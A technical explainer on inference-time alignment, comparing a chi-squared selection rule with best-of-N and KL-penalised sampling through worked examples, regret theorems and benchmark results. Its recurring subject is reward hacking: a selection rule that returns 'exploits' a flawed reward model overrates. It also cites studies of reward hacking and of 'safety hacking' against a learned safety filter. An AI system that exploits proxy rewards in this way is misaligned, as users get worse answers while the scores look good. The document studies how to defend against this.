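Setting M too low changes the distribution, because the program accepts every answer whose density ratio is above M, which acts as a cap on the ratio. *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) analyzes this case. With M = 4, the share of exploits would fall to 4.1% and the expected true reward would rise to 0.767. The cap helps here because the answers above it are exploits, but it would hurt if they were the best answers.

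### How much regularization?

The rule is greedy when β is small and stays close to the base policy when β is large. The results for the running example are below.

| β | Threshold λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.800 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.773 | 0% | 77.3% | 22.7% | 0.619 |
| 0.05 | 0.640 | 0% | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0.742 |
| 0.092 | 0.500 | 0% | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0.757 |
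| 0.2 | 0.392 | 37.8% | 59.2% | 3.0% | 0.662 |
| 1 | −0.408 | 63.6% | 35.0% | 1.4% | 0.598 |

The true reward is highest at β = 0.092, where the threshold is just high enough to exclude ordinary answers. The rule beats best-of-N's best result of 0.721 when β is between about 0.03 and 0.115. When β is below about 0.008, the rule does worse than returning a single answer at random.

At β = 0.002 or below, the rule returns only exploits. This threshold is the exploits' share of the base policy's output (0.01) times their lead in score over good answers (0.2), so if exploits were ten times rarer, it would be ten times lower. The chi-squared rule is therefore safest against the rarest errors, but only if β is large enough. If β is too low, drawing more samples will not restore the protection.

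The right β also depends on the scale of the scores. Sriraman and Block point out that multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't affect best-of-N. With β held fixed, the same change does affect the chi-squared rule. If the scores in the example were ten times larger, β = 0.05 would have the same effect as 0.005 on the original scale. The rule would return exploits 42% of the time, and its expected true reward would be 0.464.

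### Why this counts as pessimism

The rule never estimates the uncertainty of any single answer, and it gives exploits the highest density ratio of all. Its caution applies to the distribution as a whole. The argument starts by rewriting the average error of the scores under π as a weighted average under the base policy:

E over π of |r̂ − r*| = E over π_ref of [ (π/π_ref) · |r̂ − r*| ].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of the density ratio is C(π), and the average square of the error is ε_RM², so

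E over π of |r̂ − r*| ≤ √(C(π) · ε_RM²).

The reward model's error under the base policy therefore bounds its error under any other policy, and the bound grows with C(π). Subtracting this bound from the expected score gives a lower bound on the true reward. In the example, ε_RM² = 0.01.

| Way of answering | Expected score | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
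|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared rule, β = 0.05 | 0.814 | 0.187 | 0.628 | 0.742 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.879 | 0.411 | 0.468 | 0.484 |
| Exploits only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty in the rule's objective is linear in C(π), while this limit contains a square root. A second inequality connects them:

√(C(π) · ε_RM²) ≤ (β/2)·C(π) + ε_RM²/(2β).

The last term is the same for every π, so maximizing the score minus the chi-squared penalty also maximizes a lower bound on the true reward, which is what pessimism means in offline reinforcement learning. The second inequality is tightest when β = ε_RM/√C(π), or about 0.054 in the example. Huang and colleagues recommend a β of the same form in their regret theorem, with the comparison policy's coverage coefficient in place of C(π).

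This argument requires the error to be small only on average over the base policy's answers. A penalty on individual answers has a harder requirement, because the penalty must be at least as large as the error on every strange answer. However, the chi-squared rule's guarantee is weak if exploits are common. Suppose exploits made up 10% of the base policy's answers and ordinary answers 61%. With β = 0.05, the rule would return exploits 55% of the time and have an expected true reward of 0.357, compared with 0.537 for a random answer from the base policy. No other β would beat the random answer either.

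The reason is that the scores and the true rewards are negatively correlated in this second case. When β is large enough that no answer falls below the threshold, the rule's expected true reward is exactly

(base policy's true reward) + Cov(r̂, r*)/β,

where Cov is the covariance under the base policy. In the original example, this is 0.582 + 0.0161/β. With exploits at 10%, the covariance is −0.004, so moving away from the base policy makes the result worse.

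Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their theory of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. They call a reward function a proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward under a base policy. They prove that maximizing the proxy minus a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation allows a weaker penalty. They tested the penalty by training policies for traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose regulation and language model responses. Results with the chi-squared penalty tended to depend less on the penalty's strength than results with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, and the true reward was often higher.

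### Why a KL penalty is weaker

The usual penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback is the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio instead of the ratio itself. The two penalties differ most for rare answers. If exploits make up 1% of the base policy's output, a policy that returns only exploits has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 49.5. If they make up one in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about 500,000. The KL penalty only triples when exploits become 10,000 times rarer, so a high score can easily outweigh it.

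A KL penalty weights each answer by exp(r̂(y)/β), so at β = 0.05, an exploit whose estimated reward is 0.2 higher than a good answer's has a density ratio e⁴, or about 55, times as large. Under the chi-squared rule, the exploit's ratio is 2.25 times as large. The KL rule would therefore return exploits 65% of the time at this β, with an expected true reward of 0.278. Tuning β for the KL rule raises its expected true reward to at most 0.661, near β = 0.15, which is still below the chi-squared rule's 0.757.

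KL-regularized sampling can also need many more draws. Huang and colleagues note that its density ratios can be exponential in R_max/β, so rejection sampling may need about exp(R_max/β) draws, which is about 485 million when R_max = 1 and β = 0.05. Under the chi-squared rule, λ is never below the average score minus β. If no score is negative, M is at most R_max/β + 1, which is 21 for the same values.

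### The same penalty in training

InferenceTimePessimism grew out of a training method called chi-squared preference optimization. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, obtained it by changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats β·log(π/π_ref) as the score of an answer. The new method uses

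β·(π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)).

The added density ratio comes from the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a pure chi-squared penalty gives some answers a probability of zero, and a score can't be worked out from a probability of zero. InferenceTimePessimism already has the scores, so it doesn't need the logarithm.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a small example to show how the KL penalty fails. The base policy gives a safe answer, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the training data. One rare answer has a true reward of 1, and the other, like all the remaining answers, has a true reward of 0. There is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The data then don't show which of the two is good, and the reward model may give the bad one a score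 of 1 and the good one a score of 0.

Suppose this happens with n = 1,000. With β = 0.072, the KL formula returns the bad rare answer about half the time, while the chi-squared rule returns it 0.4% of the time. A larger β makes the KL formula return the bad answer less often but the worthless common answers more often. Even at its best β, the KL formula's expected true reward is about 0.03 below that of always giving the safe answer, compared with about 0.001 below for the chi-squared rule at its best β. The paper also constructs a harder case in which KL-regularized training does badly at every β.

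### Between the two penalties

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, connect the KL and chi-squared penalties through a family of divergences with a parameter α. The family approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1 and gives the chi-squared divergence, up to a constant factor, at α = 2. Their method chooses α for each prompt based on how closely the top scores cluster near the maximum. They report that the chi-squared rule resisted reward hacking but stopped improving early as N grew.

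Hsu and colleagues' formula for the chi-squared rule, however, leaves out the threshold λ. Under a KL penalty, this makes no difference, because exp((r̂ − λ)/β) equals exp(r̂/β) times a constant, which rescaling the weights removes. But under a chi-squared penalty, subtracting λ changes the relative weights and excludes low-scoring answers. At α = 2, their formula gives each answer a weight proportional to 1 + r̂/β. In the running example, these weights can't raise the expected true reward above 0.609 at any β, compared with 0.757 with the threshold. If their experiments used the same formula, that could partly explain why the rule stopped improving so early.

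## What is guaranteed as the number of samples grows?

The chi-squared rule did better than best-of-N in the running example, but the rules may compare differently on other prompts. Huang and colleagues prove bounds on regret, which is how far a rule's expected true reward falls below that of a comparison policy π*. The bounds depend only on the range of rewards (0 to R_max), the coverage coefficient of π* (C), and the reward model's error (ε_RM). Below, ≲ means "at most, ignoring constant factors".

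### A limit for every rule

The first result is a lower bound. Take any base policy, any selection rule and any value of C that is at least 16 and possible for that base policy. There is then a true reward function, a reward model and a comparison policy for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε_RM²).

In other words, every rule can fall short of π* by about ε_RM times the square root of C, however many samples it draws.

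A small example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose two unusual kinds of answer each make up 4% of the base policy's output. The reward model scores every answer at 0.5, which is correct except for one of the unusual kinds, whose true reward is 1. The mean squared error is 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01, and C = 25 for a policy that returns only the better kind. The scores can't be used to tell which kind that is. Any selection rule returns at least one of the two kinds no more than half the time. If that is the better kind, the rule's regret is at least 0.25, which is half of √(25 × 0.01).

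The rarer the unusual kinds of responses are, the larger the reward model's error on them can be for the same ε_RM. Only a more accurate reward model, or a base policy that gives good answers more often, lowers the limit.

### What best-of-N can promise

For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that

regret ≲ R_max · C · L / N + √(N · ε_RM²), where L = log(R_max/ε_RM),

once N is at least a constant times C·L. The first term, which falls as N grows, is the cost of missing good answers. The second, which rises, is the cost of overoptimization.

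The proof compares best-of-N with an imaginary helper that knows π* and chooses from the same pool. The helper uses rejection sampling to imitate π*, with density ratios capped at some number M. It can go wrong in two ways:

- The cap cuts into answers whose density ratio exceeds M. The ratio averages C under π*, so π* returns such answers with probability at most C/M.
- The helper may reject the whole pool. The chance of this is at most about exp(−N/2M).

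If M equals N divided by a logarithm, the second problem becomes negligible and the first causes a loss of about C/N times that logarithm. Best-of-N's answer never scores lower than the helper's, since both choose from the same answers.

The remaining step is to convert scores into true rewards. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind the chi-squared rule shows that the average error on the helper's answers is at most of order √(C·ε_RM²). Best-of-N can have density ratios as high as N, so its coverage coefficient can also reach N, and the average error on its answers can reach √(N·ε_RM²).

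This second term reflects a real danger. Huang and colleagues construct a bad answer that the base policy gives with probability 1/(2N) and the reward model overrates by √(N·ε_RM²). The answer is so rare that it adds only ε_RM²/2 to the mean squared error, yet it appears in at least 39% of pools of size N. With N = 50 and ε_RM = 0.1, the answer has a probability of 1% and is overrated by 0.71, much like the exploits in the running example.

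The best N balances the two terms. Ignoring R_max and the logarithm, it is about (C/ε_RM)^(2/3), and the regret bound becomes

regret ≲ (C · ε_RM²)^(1/3).

This bound shrinks more slowly than the general limit as the reward model improves. If ε_RM falls by a factor of 100, so does the limit, but this bound falls by a factor of only about 22. Huang and colleagues show that a better proof can't close the gap, because for every N there is a case where C is small and best-of-N has a regret of at least about ε_RM^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

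The hard case in that statement can depend on N, so the result rules out a formula that computes N from C and ε_RM and always gets close to the limit. Some values of N may still do well on a particular prompt, as N = 7 does in the running example.

### When no answer has a very large density ratio

Best-of-N has a better guarantee under a stricter kind of coverage, measured by C_∞ instead of C. C is the average density ratio of π* over its own answers, and C_∞ is its largest density ratio on any answer, so C_∞ is never smaller than C and can be far larger.

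The hard cases in the proofs use a sequence of increasingly rare answers to separate C from C_∞. The base policy gives answer i with probability 3/4^i and the comparison policy gives it with probability 1/2^i, so the comparison policy's density ratio to the base policy doubles at each step. The ratio stays constant after a chosen number of steps. If that number is 12, C is only 5 but C_∞ is 4,096.

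If N is about C_∞·L, best-of-N has

regret ≲ √(C_∞ · ε_RM² · L).

Apart from the logarithm, the bound is now proportional to ε_RM, as the limit is. The proof is the same, except that the helper's cap M can be set to C_∞ without loss. The term C/N then becomes exp(−N/C_∞), which quickly approaches zero as N grows. In the 12-step sequence, however, √C_∞ is 64 and √C is 2.2, so the guarantee is much weaker than the limit.

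C_∞ and C are often equal when answers are either right or wrong. If a fraction p of the base policy's answers are right, a policy that returns only those, in their original proportions, has a density ratio of 1/p on each one. Both coefficients are then 1/p, and well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal. In the running example, both are 3.45. With the constants from the proof, the bound on regret is lowest at N = 10, where it is 0.79. The comparison policy's reward is only 0.8, so the bound guarantees almost no reward, although the actual regret is 0.085.

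### The guarantee for the chi-squared rule

For any β above zero, the chi-squared rule satisfies

regret ≲ √(C · ε_RM²) + β · C + ε_RM²/β

for every N above a constant times (R_max/β)·log(R_max/(β·ε_RM)). The first term is the unavoidable limit. The second is the cost of caution, since a large β keeps the rule close to the base policy even when π* is much better. The third is the cost of trusting wrong scores, and it grows as β shrinks. N does not appear on the right-hand side. It only has to be large enough.

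Setting β to about ε_RM/√C makes all three terms the same size, so that

regret ≲ √(C · ε_RM²).

This matches the general limit up to a constant factor, and it uses C instead of the larger C_∞.

The proof is short if the program knows the threshold λ exactly. Let π be the distribution that the rule aims at and C(π) its coverage coefficient. The regret is the sum of three gaps:

1. The true reward of π* may exceed its expected score. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this gap is at most √(C·ε_RM²).
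2. The expected score of π* may exceed that of π. But π maximizes the score minus the penalty β·(C(π) − 1)/2, so this gap is at most β·(C − C(π))/2.
3. The expected score of π may exceed its true reward, by at most √(C(π)·ε_RM²). This is no more than β·C(π)/2 + ε_RM²/(2β).

Adding these makes C(π) cancel, which leaves

regret ≤ √(C · ε_RM²) + β·C/2 + ε_RM²/(2β).

The cancellation explains why the penalty works. Concentrating on a few rare answers raises C(π) and makes the scores less reliable, but the rule does this only when the gain in score is at least as large as the extra penalty. Best-of-N has no such penalty to offset the growth of its coverage coefficient.

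A practical implementation estimates λ from a pool of samples and then draws its answer by rejection sampling. Huang and colleagues show that, with enough samples, the estimated density ratios average between 0.5 and 1.5 instead of exactly 1, and rejection sampling rarely fails. These approximations change the constants in the bound and add 2·ε_RM to it.

### Testing the theorem on the running example

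With C = 3.45 and ε_RM = 0.1, the theory suggests a β of about 0.054. The table compares the simplified bound on regret with the rule's actual regret when N is very large. The first term of the bound is 0.186 in every row.

| β | Cost of caution, β·C/2 | Cost of wrong scores, ε_RM²/(2β) | Regret allowed | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.003 | 2.500 | 2.689 | 0.800 |
| 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.500 | 0.703 | 0.181 |
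| 0.05 | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.372 | 0.058 |
| 0.054 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.371 | 0.055 |
| 0.092 | 0.159 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.043 |
| 0.2 | 0.345 | 0.025 | 0.556 | 0.138 |

The suggested β is a good choice, although 0.092 does slightly better. When β is below about 0.008, the bound on regret exceeds 0.8, which is the regret from returning only exploits. The guarantee still holds for every large N, but it is uninformative because it doesn't rule out that outcome.

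Even at the best β, the regret bound of 0.371 guarantees only a true reward of at least 0.429, while a random answer from the base policy averages 0.582. The theorem therefore doesn't show that selection beats picking an answer at random here. It would do so only if exploits made up less than about a third of 1% of the base policy's answers, instead of 1%.

The full theorem, which also accounts for estimating λ, is even looser. It allows a regret of 0.71, and its proof requires about 8,800 samples. Huang and colleagues chose constants that keep the proof simple, so these figures are a poor guide to how many samples the rule needs. The theory does establish how regret changes with C, ε_RM and β.

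The earlier guarantee of 0.628 at β = 0.05 is stronger than the regret theorem's because it uses the rule's own expected score and coverage coefficient, which are known once the rule is fixed. The regret theorem must hold for every problem with the same C and ε_RM.

### How many samples are unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on computation. For any N up to about 1/ε_RM, there is a problem with R_max = 1 and a small C on which every rule using N samples has

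regret ≥ about 1/N,

up to logarithmic factors. To bring regret down to the order of ε_RM, a rule may therefore need about 1/ε_RM samples, however cleverly it chooses among them.

The sequence of increasingly rare answers shows why. A rule that picks from N draws can't return any answer more than N times as often as the base policy. The comparison policy gives answers beyond step k with total probability 1/2^k, and the base policy gives them with probability 1/4^k. If 2^k = 2N, the comparison policy returns these answers with probability 1/(2N), but the rule returns them with probability at most 1/(4N). If only these answers are good, the rule does worse than the comparison policy by an amount on the order of 1/N, even if it identifies good answers perfectly.

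At its ideal β, the chi-squared rule needs about √C·R_max/ε_RM samples, up to a logarithmic factor, which is the best possible dependence on ε_RM. Best-of-N needs fewer samples, but its guarantee is weaker. Ignoring constants and C, if ε_RM is 0.001, the chi-squared rule needs about 1,000 samples in the worst case and best-of-N needs about 100. When C_∞ is small, a few times C_∞ samples are usually enough to find a good answer.

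### What scaling-monotonic means

Huang and colleagues call the chi-squared rule scaling-monotonic because, for a fixed β, its regret bound holds for every sufficiently large N, so drawing more samples can't push the expected true reward below the level the bound sets. Best-of-N has no comparable guarantee because its regret bound grows with N.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the rule's performance always rises as N grows, although the name suggests it does. In a footnote, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that performance may decline with larger N if it starts out better than the bound requires. In their lay summary for the ICML conference, they go further than the theorem and write that "adding more compute never hurts quality".

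In the running example, expected true reward can fall as N grows. Suppose β = 0.01 and the rule is the version from the paper's experiments, which reuses one pool and falls back on best-of-N. With N = 7, this version behaves exactly like best-of-7. If the pool contains an exploit, the estimated threshold lies above the score of a good answer, so only an exploit can be selected. If the pool contains no exploit but at least one good answer, the rule returns a good one. Its expected true reward is 0.721. As N grows, the estimated threshold settles at 0.773 and the expected true reward approaches 0.619, about 0.10 lower than at N = 7. The theorem still holds, because the lower bound it guarantees on expected true reward at this β is less than 0.1.

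*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives "scaling-monotonic" a different, formal definition. With the prompt and C fixed, a rule is scaling-monotonic if, for any target δ, there are an error level ε₀ and a sample size N₀ such that regret stays below δ whenever ε_RM is at most ε₀ and N is at least N₀. Best-of-N fails this test because, for any ε_RM above zero, a large enough N can lead to high regret.

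The chi-squared rule with a fixed β also fails the formal definition. Suppose the reward model is perfect, the best answer has probability 1/C, and every other answer is worse by β·C/2. The rule has a regret of β·(C − 1)/4 however many samples it draws. With β = 0.05 and C = 10, it returns the best answer only 55% of the time, for a regret of about 0.11. To meet the definition, a developer would have to lower β as the target δ became stricter. Huang and colleagues' property limits the damage from a flawed reward model at a given β, while the formal definition requires that a nearly perfect reward model lead to nearly perfect choices. Neither requires every additional sample to help.

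### Choosing β without knowing C or ε_RM

The ideal β depends on two numbers that a developer rarely knows and that vary from prompt to prompt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that best-of-N can't achieve the same general guarantee even if both numbers are known. They suggest making N as large as the budget allows and tuning only β.

Small mistakes in β matter little for the guarantee. If β is twice or half its ideal value, the simplified bound rises by 12.5%. An error of a factor of four raises the bound by 56%, and a factor of ten triples it. Since the formula for β contains the square root of C, misjudging C by a factor of four only makes β wrong by a factor of two.

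Differences between prompts can be larger than that. Suppose ε_RM is 0.02 on two prompts, but good answers make up half of the base policy's output on the easy one and 1% on the hard one. Then C is 2 and the ideal β is 0.014 on the easy prompt, while C is 100 and the ideal β is 0.002 on the hard one.

| β | Regret allowed, easy prompt | Regret allowed, hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 (ideal for the easy prompt) | 0.057 | 0.921 |
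| 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.490 |
| 0.002 (ideal for the hard prompt) | 0.130 | 0.400 |

A compromise value of β = 0.005 keeps both bounds within about 30% of their best values. A developer who tuned β only on easy prompts would have a far worse guarantee on hard ones.

The reward model's error is harder to deal with. Measuring ε_RM on a prompt requires the true rewards of many answers to it, and a developer who had those could simply return the best answer. In practice, a developer would measure the average error on a set of labelled prompts. That average can be low even if a few prompts have many exploits. If ε_RM² on one prompt is ten times the average, the ideal β for that prompt is about three times higher, so a β tuned to the average leaves the rule too greedy where the reward model is least reliable.

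If ε_RM is known but C is not, setting β equal to ε_RM still bounds the regret, though the bound generally grows with C instead of √C. In the running example, the bound is 0.408, compared with 0.371 for the ideal β. Another option is to choose the β with the highest guaranteed true reward, calculated from the rule's own expected score and coverage coefficient. In the example, the guaranteed reward is about 0.63 for any β from 0.05 to 0.09, so the exact choice within that range would hardly matter.

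### Newer bounds

Several later papers change the assumptions behind these results. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the regret of best-of-N using the reward model's largest error on any answer instead of its mean squared error. Unlike Huang and colleagues' bound, this one does not grow without limit as N increases. It is useful when the reward model is never badly wrong. If no score is off by more than 0.1, the answer with the highest score can be at most 0.2 worse than the best one in the pool, whatever the pool's size. In the running example, the largest error is 1, so this kind of bound gives no useful guarantee.

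Hsu and colleagues use a family of error measures that lies between these two. To bound the regret of a weighted selection rule, they multiply an average of the density ratio raised to the power α by a matching average of the error, instead of using Cauchy–Schwarz. The error measure is the root mean square error at α = 2 and approaches the largest error on any answer as α approaches 1.

A higher α suits rare, large errors. For the chi-squared rule at β = 0.05, the average error in the running example is 0.072. Cauchy–Schwarz bounds it at 0.187, while the corresponding inequality with α = 3 gives 0.110. Part of the gap between the theorem and the rule's actual performance therefore comes from measuring error by its square. Sriraman and Block similarly note that the chi-squared divergence used as the penalty appears in the theory because it pairs naturally with squared error. They also reach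 a different conclusion about best-of-N when success is measured by win rate.

Di and colleagues extend the lower bound to rules that may return k answers and count only the best of them. They assume that a single answer is best and that the reward model's error on it is ε_opt. Every rule then has cases where regret is at least of the order of

ε_opt + √(C · ε_RM² / k).

Returning four answers instead of one can halve the second term. The rule fails completely only if the reward model overrates k different answers, and the same total ε_RM² has to be split among these errors. The first term doesn't shrink, because underrating the best answer can keep it off the list however long the list is. For best-of-N, the lower bound is on the order of √(N·ε_RM²/k) once N exceeds C, so it still grows with N.

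The limit is worse if no reward function can describe people's preferences. People might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) studies this case and looks for a policy that no other policy beats. It measures failure by the duality gap, which is zero for such a policy. The best achievable gap is of the order of ε·C_uni, where ε is the error of the preference model and C_uni is a coverage coefficient that doesn't depend on a single comparison policy. Even if C_uni were equal to C, the limit would be worse because the coefficient is no longer under a square root. With an error of 0.01 and a coefficient of 25, the rate is 0.25 instead of 0.05, ignoring constants.

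The chi-squared rule also works with a safety filter, but its guarantee then has a narrower meaning. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) first restricts the base policy to answers that a learned safety model accepts, then applies the same formula to scores clipped to a fixed range. The threshold is again unique, so no density ratio exceeds the width of that range divided by β, plus 1. But this ratio is relative to the filtered policy. If the filter accepts only 2% of the base policy's output, an answer's ratio relative to the original base policy can be 50 times higher. Unsafe answers that the filter wrongly accepts can make up a large share of the filtered answers.

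All of these results take the reward model as given. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) instead studies the case where a program has to learn from examples which answers are acceptable. The pessimistic approach keeps every reward function that fits the examples and gives each answer the lowest reward that any of them assigns. If one of these functions accepts only answer A and another accepts only answer B, both answers get the lowest reward, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. The paper gives an example where such ties prevent the pessimistic approach from learning, and turns to a different algorithm that handles them more carefully.

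## Does the chi-squared rule beat ordinary best-of-N in experiments?

The chi-squared rule has a better worst-case guarantee than best-of-N, but its measured advantage is small. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, it clearly helped with the weakest of four reward models but made little measurable difference with the other three, except in one case where it did much worse.

The team used three sets of problems with checkable answers: the roughly 1,000 test problems in GSM8K, 512 problems from the harder MATH collection, and about 200 college-level multiple-choice questions on mathematics and chemistry from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. The base policies were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each generated about 20,000 answers to every problem, and the team drew 50 random pools of each size it tested from those answers. The reward models ranged from OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters,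 to ArmoRM, with about 7 billion.

### Accuracy at the full budget

The main comparison gave both rules N = 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the results for Phi-3-Mini, a base policy with 3.8 billion parameters. Each figure is the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base policy, so an increase of 10% would take accuracy from 50% to 55%. The values after ± are standard errors.

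| Task and rule | OASST | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, chi-squared | 0.87 ± 0.94 | 5.61 ± 0.92 | 12.03 ± 0.90 | 12.44 ± 0.88 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 1.13 | 4.10 ± 1.08 | 12.12 ± 0.95 | 13.12 ± 0.96 |
| MMLU, chi-squared | −0.71 ± 4.76 | 14.29 ± 5.24 | 24.48 ± 5.55 | 21.12 ± 5.58 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.61 ± 5.50 | 7.57 ± 6.05 | 25.41 ± 6.10 | 16.20 ± 6.42 |
| MATH, chi-squared | 3.41 ± 3.84 | 18.36 ± 4.02 | 41.47 ± 4.30 | 26.72 ± 3.98 |
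| MATH, best-of-N | 3.32 ± 3.98 | 15.36 ± 4.27 | 41.74 ± 4.35 | 21.72 ± 4.19 |

Only one of the 12 differences is clearly larger than the noise. On GSM8K with OASST, the chi-squared rule was 6.5 points ahead, which is more than four standard errors of the difference. The gaps of 6.7 points on MMLU with the Gemma reward model and 5.0 points on MATH with ArmoRM are each less than one standard error of the difference. These calculations treat the two results as independent, but both rules answered the same problems, so a paired comparison might detect smaller differences.

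Huang and colleagues published similar tables for Phi-3-Small, Mistral-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, bringing the total to 44 comparisons. The results show a pattern when grouped by reward model. A difference counts as clear here if it exceeds two standard errors.

| Reward model | Chi-squared ahead | Tied | Best-of-N ahead | Clear differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 10 | 1 | 0 | 5, all for chi-squared |
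| Gemma | 10 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Llama | 4 | 0 | 7 | None |
| ArmoRM | 4 | 0 | 7 | 1, for best-of-N |

The chi-squared rule helped most with the OASST reward model, whose top-scoring answers were often wrong. With the two reward models that usually gave the largest gains, best-of-N beat the rule more often than not, but its lead was nearly always smaller than the noise. The exception was Mistral-7B on GSM8K with ArmoRM, where best-of-N raised accuracy by 63.7% and the chi-squared rule raised it by 53.2%.

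### A tuned rule against an untuned one

These tables favour the chi-squared rule because they show it at its best β, while best-of-N runs at its full sample budget, where N is large and overoptimization is worst. A developer who could tune β could presumably tune N as well.

The tables set a minimum for the accuracy of best-of-N at its best N, though they don't report that accuracy. With N = 1, best-of-N is the base policy, so its lift is zero. On the problems used for tuning, a tuned N can't do worse than N = 1 or N = 8,192. This minimum changes how to interpret the five clear wins for the chi-squared rule.

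| Base policy and task, with OASST | Chi-squared | Best-of-N, N = 8,192 | Best-of-N, tuned N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | 0.87 ± 0.94 | −5.61 | At least 0 |
| Phi-3-Small, GSM8K | 0.25 ± 0.88 | −3.06 | At least 0 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.15 ± 1.77 | −12.10 | At least 0 |
| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 5.20 ± 1.33 | −4.35 | At least 0 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 10.32 ± 6.51 | −20.13 | At least 0 |

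In three of the five cases, the chi-squared rule was within two standard errors of the base policy. It avoided the damage that best-of-N caused, but returning one answer at random would have avoided it too. Only the Mistral and Llama results on GSM8K show a clear gain over the base policy.

Even those two gains might disappear if N were tuned, since best-of-N with OASST raised accuracy on GSM8K before lowering it. Yu and colleagues used the same reward model and probably the same Llama model, and accuracy in their tests fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% by N = 512. If it was no higher at N = 8,192, and that was 4.35% below the base policy, then the base policy's accuracy was at most 74.8% and the peak was at least 6% above it. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different prompts, but it is close to the chi-squared rule's 5.2%.

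A second comparison plots accuracy against N, with β tuned. On GSM8K with OASST, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the chi-squared rule's kept improving. But the plotted version of the rule falls back on best-of-N when rejection sampling accepts no response, which happens mostly when N is small compared with 1/β. The rule therefore shares much of best-of-N's early gain, and their accuracies diverge only as N grows.

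The experiments also only partly show how much computation is saved. Huang and colleagues show that a larger β lets rejection sampling accept an answer after fewer draws, but the program had already used all 8,192 scores to estimate the threshold λ. A developer would save samples only by estimating the threshold from a smaller pool.

### How much β matters

With OASST on GSM8K and N fixed at 8,192, raising β improved accuracy and lowered the average score of the returned answers, as one would expect when the highest scores are misleading. The result also helps explain the small lifts in the OASST column, because a rule with a large β stays close to the base policy.

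A developer usually has to fix β in advance, so the curves at fixed β are more informative than those at the best β. Huang and colleagues plotted them for Mistral-7B on a selection of tasks and reward models. Over a fairly wide range of β, the chi-squared rule lost less accuracy than best-of-N as N grew, but avoiding the loss entirely usually required tuning β. At small β, the rule's accuracy also dipped slightly as N grew, which they attribute to the rule falling back on best-of-N. In two of the four cases plotted, ordinary best-of-N kept improving as N grew.

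This robustness is probably the best practical argument for the rule. If N is too large, best-of-N can do worse than the base policy, as it did with OASST in nine of the 11 comparisons. A moderately wrong β seems to do less harm, though the published tables don't show how much it lowers accuracy.

### Why right-or-wrong answers narrow the gap

Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong. The two coverage coefficients, C and C_∞, are then equal, and best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to the theoretical limit, so the chi-squared rule can improve on it only slightly.

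This explains why tuned best-of-N should do well, but the tables use N = 8,192. At that size, reward model errors contribute about 90 times ε_RM to the best-of-N bound, ignoring constants. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless ε_RM is below about 0.011, which would require a very accurate reward model. The theory therefore doesn't explain why best-of-N held up so well at the full budget with the Llama reward model and ArmoRM.

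A plot of scores for one GSM8K problem suggests a simpler reason. ArmoRM's highest score went to a right answer, so best-of-N always returns a right answer once the pool is large enough. This depends only on the order of the top scores, so it can happen even when ε_RM is large.

The authors expect the chi-squared rule to have a larger advantage when grading is finer, for example when the judge checks each proof as well as its final answer. Under such grading, the ideal policy may strongly favour a few excellent answers, so C_∞ can be much larger than C. The authors left testing this to future work.

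Their one experiment without right-or-wrong grading used 128 prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. Gemma-2-2B wrote the answers, and GPT-4o-mini compared each selected answer with an unselected one from the same model. Because the judge was expensive, the team drew five pools of answers per prompt instead of 50. The broad trends resembled those on the other tasks, but the results were too noisy to show which rule did better.

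### Is the rule too conservative?

Yu and colleagues call the chi-squared rule "overly conservative in practice" and link this to poor results at moderate N. They add that it struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-tuned N for most combinations of base policy and reward model. Their own experiments tested caution but not the chi-squared rule, so their criticism is based on Huang and colleagues' results.

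A simple case shows when conservatism is costly. Suppose a reward model scores every right answer g points above every wrong one, and the base policy is right with probability p. The chi-squared rule returns only right answers if β is at most p·g. With a larger β, its accuracy for large N is

p + p(1 − p)·g/β.

With g = 1 and β = 0.2, the rule is always right on problems the base policy solves half the time (p = 0.5). On problems the base policy solves 5% of the time, the rule is right only 29% of the time, however many answers the program draws, while best-of-100 would be right 99% of the time. Compressing the scores to g = 0.1 with the same β also lowers the rule's accuracy on the p = 0.5 problems, from 100% to 62.5%.

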